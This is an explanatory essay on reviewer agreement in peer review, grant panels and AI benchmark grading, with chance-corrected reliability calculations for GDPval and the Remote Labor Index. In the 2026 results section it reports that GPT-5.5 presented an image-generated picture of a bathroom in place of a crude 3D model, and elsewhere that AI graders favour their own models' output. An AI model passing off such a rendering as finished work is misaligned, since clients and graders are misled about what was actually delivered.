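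Luck alone does not seem to explain the low agreement on talks and spotlights in the top row. The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at nearly 0.6. If scores follow a bell curve, committees that each choose the best 3% should then agree on about a quarter of their choices. They chose 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, or about 11%. These numbers are small, but the shortfall has a plausible cause. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the choice also depends on how much a paper would interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score.

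Similarly, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Chance alone would produce some of this gap, because reviewers agree by chance less often on whichever verdict is rarer. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

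### What the area chairs said

After the 2021 conference announced its decisions, the organisers gave the area chairs of the 203 disputed papers, and their senior chairs, access to the other committee's reviews. The organisers received replies about 99 of these papers, and heard from both committees about only 18.

In 48% of the replies, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In their comments, the chairs said that some committees had felt more generous, some had disagreed about the value of a contribution, and some had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

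Two committees may disagree because one missed an error in a proof, which is a mistake, or because they value the paper differently, which may reflect different standards. The organisers didn't count how often each occurred. They found a flaw they considered fatal in four papers that one committee had accepted, and rejected them, which suggests that decisive errors explain few of the 203 disagreements. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so these papers are hard to describe as borderline.

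The replies are weak evidence, since the chairs were judging their own decisions and those who answered may have been the most committed. The marks that chairs made before they knew of the experiment are more useful. If a decision marked as movable counts as agreeing with the neighbouring decision, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But this rule would also lower disagreement between random committees, and Beygelzimer and colleagues did not recalculate that rate, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

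### From committees to single reviewers

A committee's decision draws on several reviews, so its reliability is little direct evidence of a single reviewer's. Cortes and Lawrence estimated single-reviewer reliability by splitting each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With severity removed, quality accounts for half of the variation (1.28 / 2.55), which would make single-reviewer reliability 0.50.

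They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each average includes at least three reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single reviewer's reliability is 0.50, averages of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only about 0.29.

Their simulation also suggests that 0.50 is too high. It assumed three reviewers and scores that were half opinion, and it predicted that each committee would accept about 63% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees accepted about 50%, which is what a correlation of 0.55 predicts. The estimate may be too high because the model was fitted mainly to scores from reviewers of the same copy, who discussed the paper and may have moved their scores closer together.

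The 2021 figures avoid this problem because reviewers gave their first scores before discussing the papers. The two committees' averages of these scores correlated at 0.575, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.31 if each committee had three reviewers, or 0.25 if it had four. After discussion the correlation was 0.586, so discussion hardly increased agreement between the committees.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found similar agreement in a much larger dataset, the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. One reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers.

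*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), by an independent researcher, used public reviews to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, based on 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper. The actual rate was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers, so the method overstated how consistent reviewing was. Adding random variation in how committees turn scores into decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%.

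Huang also found that, with the number of reviewers held at two, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When the analysis included withdrawn papers, the increase was only 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent increase therefore came from changes in which papers stayed in the process.

### Journal reviewers

Journal reviewers usually judge manuscripts alone, so their ratings give a more direct measure of single-reviewer reliability. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel reliability of 0.51 for two such reviewers and 0.61 for three. The number of reviewers needed depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

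The 0.34 comes from a method that lets the true reliability vary between studies. A simpler method, which assumes that all studies measure the same reliability and gives large studies more weight, produced 0.23. Reliabilities were lower in larger studies and in studies that described the reviewers' rating scale. Bornmann and colleagues therefore consider the high published figures less credible than the low ones.

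One step in the calculation, by contrast, probably makes the average slightly too low. Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34 were ordinary correlations between reviewers, which the calculation in effect squares. But a correlation between two reviewers is already an estimate of single-reviewer reliability, so squaring it makes reviewers look less consistent than they were.

The kappa of 0.17 also has critics. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports on a German journal whose reviewers recommended revision more often than acceptance or rejection. It argues that Cohen's kappa understates agreement and that an alternative version shows peer review working well. But the alternative only changes how much agreement is attributed to chance. The reviewers still agreed substantially only on acceptance, not on rejection, the reverse of the pattern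 at NeurIPS.

### Grant panels

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They examined 43 reviewers' scores and written comments on 25 real applications and found no agreement in either. Reviewers also differed in how they turned an application's strengths and weaknesses into a score. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed from one another.

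The estimated single-reviewer reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, which placed them in roughly the top 18%. Reviewers who can easily tell a good application from a bad one may still be unable to rank the good ones. With only a few reviews of each application, the usual statistical method can also give an estimate of zero when the true reliability is higher.

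*Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* examined 72 proposals of every quality from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, each with three reviewers. It estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method. When only the best-rated proposals were kept, the estimates dropped and were sometimes zero. The paper's claim that reliability exceeds 0.6 over the full range appears to refer to the average of about three reviewers, since the Spearman–Brown formula turns a single-reviewer reliability of 0.37 into 0.64 for three.

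Erosheva and colleagues also collected single-reviewer reliabilities from earlier studies, most of which were lower than their own:

| Funder or organisation | Proposals | Range covered | Single-reviewer reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | All | 0.18–0.37 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 260 | All | 0.14–0.41 |
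| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | All | 0.26 |

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, on a European fellowship programme, is one exception. It reports very high agreement between experts even before they discussed a proposal, but cautions that differences in procedure and statistics make comparisons with other studies difficult.

The objection to the finding of zero agreement is a sound argument against the claim that grant review is wholly arbitrary, but it should not reassure applicants much. When a funder can support only one application in ten, it has to choose among the good ones, where reviewers agree least. Erosheva and colleagues note, however, that these reviewers were scoring on a scale meant for all applications. The reviewers might separate the best ones better if a funder asked them to do only that.

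### Agreement created by discussion

Grant panels meet to talk, and a panel's final scores usually look far more consistent than the reviewers' first ones. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, filmed four mock NIH panels with 42 reviewers in all, who appear to have supplied most of the 2018 data as well. Three reviewers on each panel scored an application alone, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave a final score. The table shows chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha):

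| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The between-panel figures compare the panels' average scores, so the figure for scores before the meeting is higher than the within-panel one. Discussion made the members of a panel agree with each other, but not with the other panels. One application received a final score of 20 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale from 10 to 90, and a third panel ranked it too low to discuss.

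In one filmed meeting, the three assigned reviewers had each announced a score of 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5, and the panel's final score was 50. Another panel, which had settled on a different idea of what the numbers meant, gave the same application 30.

Agreement within panels comes partly from the rules. Members not assigned to an application are expected to score it within the range the assigned reviewers announce, or to say openly that they will not. Some of the growing distance between panels comes from how applications were selected for discussion. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had already scored it well, so the early scores of any two panels that discussed it were bound to be close. Discussion may therefore have failed to bring panels together,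 rather than driven them apart. That reading fits the 2021 NeurIPS scores. It also fits a Finnish experiment, cited by Pier and colleagues, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

Choosing reviewers differently doesn't seem to help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects on agreement from factors such as reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), which covers proposals to use a radio telescope in Chile, differences in reviewers' career stage changed how often they agreed on which of two proposals to rank higher by less than one percentage point.

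### AI reviewers

*APRES* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on the NeurIPS ones, with AI models in place of the committees. Many pairs of models agreed more often than the human committees had. But running one model twice measures only occasion noise, because both runs share the model's preferences and blind spots. Models from different families are a better stand-in for two independent committees, and some of those pairs agreed less often than random decisions would.

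If AI reviewers rarely say no, as the title *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* states, much of their agreement may also be due to chance. Two reviewers who each accepted 90% of papers at random would agree 82% of the time, more often than the 2021 committees, which agreed 77% of the time.

Human reviewers may also use AI to write their reviews. If several reviewers of a paper relied on the same model, their agreement would rise partly because they shared its errors. Cortes and Lawrence argue that it can be better for committees' errors to vary, so that no particular type of paper is always rejected.

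## GDPval: professionals comparing AI and human work

After allowing for chance, the professionals who graded work for GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, agreed only slightly more than the NeurIPS committees did, even though they could compare each AI deliverable with a human one. Such a comparison ought to make grading easier than peer review, where reviewers score each paper against their own standard.

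### The grading arrangement

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, which professionals wrote from their own work experience. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of them, five for each of GDPval's 44 occupations, and had human experts grade AI systems on these. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples of the work. In another task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a branded PDF guide to handling reservations, with screenshots. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, but half take five hours or less and the longest takes 100.

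Each AI system produced three deliverables per task, and three graders from the same occupation compared each one with the human's, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per system. Graders saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour. According to the revised version of the study, Patwardhan and colleagues required graders to have at least four years of full-time work in the occupation and accepted about one applicant in ten.

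The grading was only partly blind. OpenAI's systems often used em dashes, Claude's work was often in the first person, and Grok's sometimes included the name Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work and distrusted AI might have marked it down. If most graders did the same, they would have agreed more often without judging quality any better.

All nine comparisons on a task also use the same human deliverable. If the professional who made it did a poor job, every AI system will do well on that task, and adding graders won't correct for that.

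### From 70.8% to chance-corrected agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They measured agreement between two verdicts as one minus the absolute difference between their scores. Averaging this over all pairs of graders for each deliverable, and then over all deliverables with at least two graders, gave 70.8%.

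How much of this is luck depends on how often graders preferred the AI's work. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two unrelated verdicts with those proportions would both favour the AI in 15% of cases (0.39²) and both favour the human in 37% (0.61²), so they would agree 52% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is then

(0.708 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.39

This is an illustration, because it combines a win rate for one system with an agreement rate pooled over seven, and the 70.8% includes ties. It is also unclear whether the 39.0% does. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's work better, but AIgazine, a news site, gives GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties together. The result does not change much under other assumptions:

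| Assumed verdicts | Agreement expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferred 50%, human 50% | 50% | 0.42 |
| AI preferred 39%, human 61% | 52% | 0.39 |
| AI preferred 30%, ties 9%, human 61% | 55% | 0.35 |

With a single-grader reliability of 0.39, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.65 for a panel of three. That is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular AI deliverable is better than the human one, but the benchmark is mainly meant to compare whole systems. If the nine verdicts on a task agree as much as the three verdicts on one deliverable do, a win rate over 220 tasks has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

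The win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues give for single occupations are much less precise. Each is based on five tasks, so by the same calculation its standard error is about 15 points. A 15-point gap between an AI system's win rates on accountants' and lawyers' work could easily be due to chance.

### Second opinions on lost comparisons

Patwardhan and colleagues also showed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's to other experts from the same occupation. These experts could rate the AI's work as catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), bad (unfit for use), or acceptable but weaker than the human's. They could also disagree with the first grader and say the AI's work was better.

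Graders said the AI's work was better in 23% of ratings. They rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29%, including roughly 3% "catastrophic". Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", so most lost comparisons did not involve unusable work.

The 23% is close to what the illustration above predicts. If experts disagree in 29.2% of comparisons, then in half of those, or 14.6% of all comparisons, the first expert prefers the human's work and the second prefers the AI's. The first expert prefers the human's work in 61% of all comparisons, so a second expert should reverse 14.6/61, or 24%, of the AI's losses. If the two experts' verdicts were unrelated, the second would reverse 39% of them.

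The same arithmetic suggests that a second expert would reverse 37% of the AI's wins (14.6/39), a larger share than of its losses. Anyone who uses a single expert's verdicts to list the tasks on which GPT-5 outperforms a professional can therefore expect a second expert to dispute more than a third of them.

The match may be partly luck. The fourth option was worded as disagreement with the original grader, so the second experts could infer the earlier verdict and may have leaned towards it. They also had no option for a tie, so some who thought the two deliverables equally good may have chosen "acceptable but subpar".

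### Agreement as AI work approaches human quality

Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest AI systems. They explain that graders can more easily tell a weak system's work from a human's and are less likely to prefer it.

As the quality gap between the AI's and the human's work narrows, grading becomes less reliable. The mix of verdicts also changes, which lowers agreement by chance but doesn't itself make grading less reliable. Agreement by chance is high when the human's work nearly always wins and lowest when each side wins half the comparisons.

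A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each expert forms an impression of how much better one deliverable is and votes for the AI's if the impression favours it. The impression combines a real difference, which varies from task to task, with the expert's own error, and both follow a bell curve. If the impressions of two experts correlate at 0.6 whichever system they judge, the model predicts the following (the first three win rates are real ones from the benchmark):

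| AI system | AI preferred | Predicted agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 86% | 78% | 0.34 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 75% | 59% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 72% | 52% | 0.41 |
| Hypothetical equal of the human | 50% | 70% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Hypothetical superior | 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.37 |

The agreement rate falls by 16 points between GPT-4o and a system that equals the human, even though the experts in the model are equally good at grading in every row. Chance-corrected agreement rises slightly. A falling agreement rate alone is therefore not evidence that experts are finding the work harder to judge. The rate should rise again once AI systems win most comparisons.

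The other effect does make grading less reliable. As AI deliverables improve, missing files and wrong formats become rarer, and the remaining differences may be small compared with the experts' errors. If the real differences shrank by a third while the errors stayed the same, the correlation between two experts' impressions would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. At equal win rates, agreement would then fall from 70% to 63%, and chance-corrected agreement from 0.41 to 0.26. The reliability of a three-grader panel would fall from 0.68 to 0.52.

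Which effect dominates in GDPval is unknown. Patwardhan and colleagues chart agreement for each system but don't correct it for chance. The graders' reasons suggest that the second effect could matter. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy and following instructions. Two experts could agree completely on how versions of the concierge's guide compare on both qualities and still prefer different versions, if one cared more about a polished layout and the other about a complete list of steps.

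The quality gap also depends on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on PowerPoint tasks. Ignoring ties, two graders whose verdicts were unrelated would agree by chance about 76% of the time on the text and 50% on the slides. Experts who grade both equally well would therefore seem to agree much more about text, so a company that used raw agreement to decide which work needs extra graders could choose wrongly.

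### The AI grader

OpenAI also built an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to do the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric. Experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts from the same occupation reviewed them. A model then suggested refinements, which an expert checked.

The AI grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. That is 93% of the human agreement rate, but chance alone would produce most of the agreement in both cases. If the AI grader preferred the AI's work as often as the experts did, its chance-corrected agreement with an expert would be 0.28, about 72% of the 0.39 between two experts.

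The AI grader agreed with experts less often when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable systems. The narrowing quality gap between AI and human work could explain some of this, since experts also agreed with each other less often about strong systems. But the AI grader came closest to the level of agreement between experts on other companies' systems, which suggests that it is also biased. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own output. Running such a grader repeatedly would not average out the bias.

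Both agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the AI grader often failed to grade them or was unlikely to grade them reliably. Some required internet access or a programming language other than Python, and the grader had trouble with fonts and with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts and don't regard the AI grader as a full substitute.

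### Later figures

The study's revised version for ICLR 2026 keeps both 70.8% and 65.7%. The scores have changed a great deal since then. In a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, the best system won or tied against the professionals roughly 74% of the time. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that the newest systems matched or beat humans in about 80% of cases, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). He said the grader could be human or automatic, so these results may not all come from experts.

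No new figure for expert agreement seems to have been published with these scores. The 70.8% therefore comes from graders comparing human work with that of 2025's systems, most of which still lost more comparisons than they won. Agreement today could be higher if clear AI wins have replaced clear AI losses, or lower if most comparisons are now between two good deliverables.

OpenAI has also made an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor. Without knowing how many tasks there were and how much the graders agreed, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain is noise.

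Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, runs its own version of GDPval with AI graders. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single grader with a rotating panel of three in June 2026, partly to reduce the effect of any one grader's quirks. This should help with biases specific to one model, but not with biases that all three share.

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its makers count the original 71% agreement figure as one of GDPval's problems and report a pass rate instead. The criticism is fair for individual verdicts but much weaker for a system's overall win rate, where most of the graders' independent errors cancel out.

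*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that uses GDPval's agreement formula, shows most clearly how much agreement depends on what graders are asked. Its graders decided whether each deliverable met specific criteria, such as a computed value within a tolerance or a required field, rather than choosing between deliverables. They agreed 99.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Chance would have produced only 82% agreement even if 90% of the verdicts had been passes, so the near-unanimity is mostly real. However, the graders did not have to judge the work's overall quality.

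When graders do have to decide that for themselves, agreement is much lower. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders each wrote their own rubric for the same business questions and then scored the answers independently. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. This can't be compared directly with GDPval's 70.8%, because GDPval's formula would give partial credit to scores further apart. For instance, it would count two scores 15 points apart as 85% agreement, while the business study would count them as a miss.

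## The Remote Labor Index: high agreement when almost everything fails

Graders can also agree very often because nearly all the work they see gets the same verdict. This happened with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI's deliverable was acceptable, far more often than GDPval's graders did. But the best AI system at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects.

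The benchmark has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's deliverable. One client wants five short 3D animations to advertise a pair of earbuds, and another wants a floor plan, furniture layouts and designs for a bathroom. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

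### A reasonable client's verdict

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design work. So they replaced the rubrics with a single holistic judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work.

A grader reads the brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable, compares the AI's with it and explains the verdict in writing. The verdict is that the AI's work would not be accepted, is as good as the freelancer's, or is better, and the last two count as passes. A majority of three graders decides, and an AI system's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Some deliverables had only two graders, presumably because a third vote could not change the result when the first two agreed.

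Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give some support to the worry about rubrics in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested AI systems on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the best ones averaged 65% on its rubrics. Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A deliverable that meets two thirds of the criteria may therefore be far from usable.

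The freelancer's deliverable gives graders a concrete standard, which most open-ended tasks lack. Graders also learned in training to excuse a minor flaw in the AI's work if the freelancer's had a similar one. But they have to imagine the client, and two graders may imagine different ones. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, includes an engagement ring designed by Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center considers it much better than earlier AI attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone are rounded and look low-effort. A jeweller would probably agree, but a customer looking at the picture might not notice the prongs.

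Mazeika and colleagues modelled their approach on peer review of papers and grants, where agreement between individual reviewers is fairly low, so 94.4% agreement looks surprisingly high.

### What 94.4% is worth

The paper gives neither a formula for the agreement rate nor the number of deliverables it is based on. The rate seems to mean that two graders of the same deliverable gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 94.4% of the time. The paper also doesn't report how often individual graders passed a deliverable, so any correction for chance agreement has to assume a pass rate.

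Suppose each grader passed 3% of deliverables, slightly more than the best system's automation rate. If their verdicts were unrelated, two graders would both fail a deliverable 94.09% of the time (0.97²) and both pass it 0.09% of the time (0.03²), so they would agree 94.18% of the time. The observed agreement was 94.4%, so kappa is (0.944 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.04. On this assumption, the graders agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

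The result changes quickly with the assumed pass rate:

| Deliverables each grader passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Chance that a second grader confirms a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

In 5.6% of pairs, the two grades differed. Each of those pairs includes one pass, so the pass rate must be at least 2.8%. The 94.4% agreement rate could come from graders who never passed the same deliverable or from graders who agreed well on which deliverables should pass.

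The published automation rates narrow the range. They correspond to 25 passes among 1,440 deliverables (240 for each of six AI systems), or about 17 in 1,000. When a panel splits two to one, two of its three pairs of graders disagree, so 84 panels in 1,000 must split for 5.6% of pairs to disagree.

At one extreme, all 17 successful deliverables passed unanimously, and the 84 split panels had one pass each. That makes 135 passes among 3,000 verdicts, a pass rate of 4.5% and a kappa of 0.35. At the other extreme, all 17 passed by two votes to one, and the other 67 split panels had one pass each. That makes 101 passes, a pass rate of 3.4% and a kappa of 0.14.

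For every deliverable that passed, about four or five failed even though one grader would have accepted them. A benchmark with one grader per deliverable would have reported automation rates at least twice as high.

This calculation assumes that the 94.4% comes from a typical mix of the six systems' deliverables. It also leaves out a later check in which the researchers re-examined every deliverable the graders had passed. If the researchers overturned half of those passes, kappa was between 0.26 and 0.52. The 94.4% could instead be the share of deliverables on which all three graders agreed, which would put kappa between 0.21 and 0.46. Three graders whose verdicts were unrelated would all agree that often if each passed 1.9% of deliverables.

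Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked graders' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. That target was too easy because almost every deliverable failed. Two graders who each passed 8% of deliverables at random would have met it, and so would a grader who failed everything without looking at the work. A better test would include some deliverables that deserve to pass, such as a second freelancer's work on the same brief.

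This doesn't mean the graders were careless. Many failures were obvious, such as eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Graders can easily agree on such cases, but that agreement adds little to kappa. The benchmark's main finding in 2025, that AI systems failed nearly all the projects, doesn't depend on a high kappa, since even a single grader's verdicts would have put the pass rate at only about 3% to 5%. Which projects passed is much less certain.

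### Checking the passes and the failures

Re-examining passes guards against accepting bad work. To check whether graders had also failed good work, two of the researchers graded one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects. They found no wrongly failed deliverables and calculated, with 95% confidence, that graders wrongly failed at most 5.8% of deliverables.

That limit, 5.8%, is the error rate at which 50 clean results in a row would still happen 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰ = 0.05). It would be small if AI systems passed half the projects, but it is more than twice the best system's automation rate of 2.5%. If graders had wrongly failed 5.8% of deliverables, that system's true rate would have been about 8%. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 checks without an error.

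### Choosing between two AI deliverables

When almost everything fails, pass-or-fail verdicts give little information about which AI system is better. At launch, the best system passed six projects and the worst passed two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare two AI deliverables for the same project, using the freelancer's work as a reference. Graders judged which deliverable was closer to being acceptable and which was better overall, and could declare a tie on either question. The researchers then calculated a score for each system from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank school essays.

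Two graders chose the same verdict out of three 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one saw a tie and the other had a preference. Under GDPval's formula, the agreement rate would be 75.5%, above GDPval's own 70.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% agreement with the 33% expected from random verdicts. With three options, chance agreement is 33% only if graders use all three equally often, and otherwise it is higher. At 33%, kappa is (0.569 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.35. If half of the verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly between the other two options, chance agreement would be 37.5% and kappa 0.31.

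The two agreement rates are 37 points apart, but they may be about the same after correcting for chance. So the graders were not necessarily better at deciding whether a client would accept a deliverable than at choosing between two deliverables.

The low rate of opposite verdicts is the most encouraging figure, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that graders nearly always agree on which deliverable is better. How well that conclusion holds depends on how many verdicts were ties. If a third were ties, graders who both had a preference chose opposite deliverables about 12% of the time. If half were ties, the rate was about 19%. Random choices would be opposite half the time, so the graders did share a sense of which work was better.

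### Eleven minutes for days of work

Graders had up to 20 minutes to decide whether a deliverable passed and took 11.4 minutes on average. They had up to 30 minutes to compare two AI deliverables and took 17.4 minutes on average. The freelancers had worked on a project about 150 times as long as a grader spent judging an AI's version of it. GDPval's graders took over an hour to grade much shorter tasks.

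Gradings could be short in 2025 because one fatal flaw was enough to fail a deliverable, and the instructions told graders to stop when they found one. Passing a deliverable takes longer, since the grader has to check everything the client would. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that grading would take longer and agreement would fall as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

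The July 2026 update includes a flaw that a quick grader could miss. For the bathroom project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a grader would discover only by opening it.

### The 2026 results

By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached an automation rate of 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%. Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%, a difference of one project.

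The Center for AI Safety's July update did not include a new agreement rate, the number of graders or the grading time, and no later figures seem to have been published. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still listed the 94.4% agreement rate from launch next to the July scores, and still described three graders and a majority vote. The page calls manual grading time-consuming and expensive, which may be why nobody has repeated the measurement.

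The old agreement figure almost certainly no longer applies. If kappa stayed at 0.35, the most optimistic value from the automation rates above, two graders would agree about 83% of the time if each passed 16% of deliverables, and about 69% of the time if each passed 41%. As with GDPval, such a fall alone would not show that grading had become worse.

A drop to 69% agreement would still change how the benchmark works. The first two graders would disagree on 31% of deliverables, up from 5.6%, and each of those would need a third grader. Nearly half of all three-grader panels would split two to one. Re-examining every pass would also take more work, because a system with a 41.3% pass rate has 99 passes instead of six.

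The Center's attempt to automate the grading had the same problem. Its AI grader opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the grader's pass rate on four earlier systems roughly matched the 3.3% that humans gave them. On newer systems, the grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the humans did.

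The Center blames the AI grader's weakness at operating professional software. The calibration set was unlikely to expose this weakness, because more than 96% of its deliverables had failed. An AI grader that passed 3.3% of the deliverables, all of which the humans had failed, would still have agreed with the humans on about 93% of the set.

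## AI work graded against rubrics

Many benchmarks of professional work use rubrics, which replace one large question, whether the work is good, with many small ones that graders are more likely to agree on. The Remote Labor Index gave up on rubrics because an AI's deliverable could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional.

### One memo and four criteria

Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI system for a memo on whether to renew its warehouse lease. A property expert writes yes-or-no criteria for grading the memo and weights each by importance. Criteria that describe faults get negative weights. The AI's memo recommends renewal, states the deadline for giving notice, compares renewal with one other site and mentions a second site in passing. It also quotes a rent that isn't in the client's files.

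| Criterion | Weight | Grader's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends clearly whether to renew | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Compares renewal with at least two other sites | +6 | No | 0 |
| States the deadline for giving notice | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Quotes a rent that is not in the client's files | −5 | Yes | −5 |

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) score AI answers to 1,100 legal and financial questions. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Each criterion had to test one thing and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the sum of the positive criterion weights, so an answer that earns 9 points when those weights sum to 20 scores 45%.

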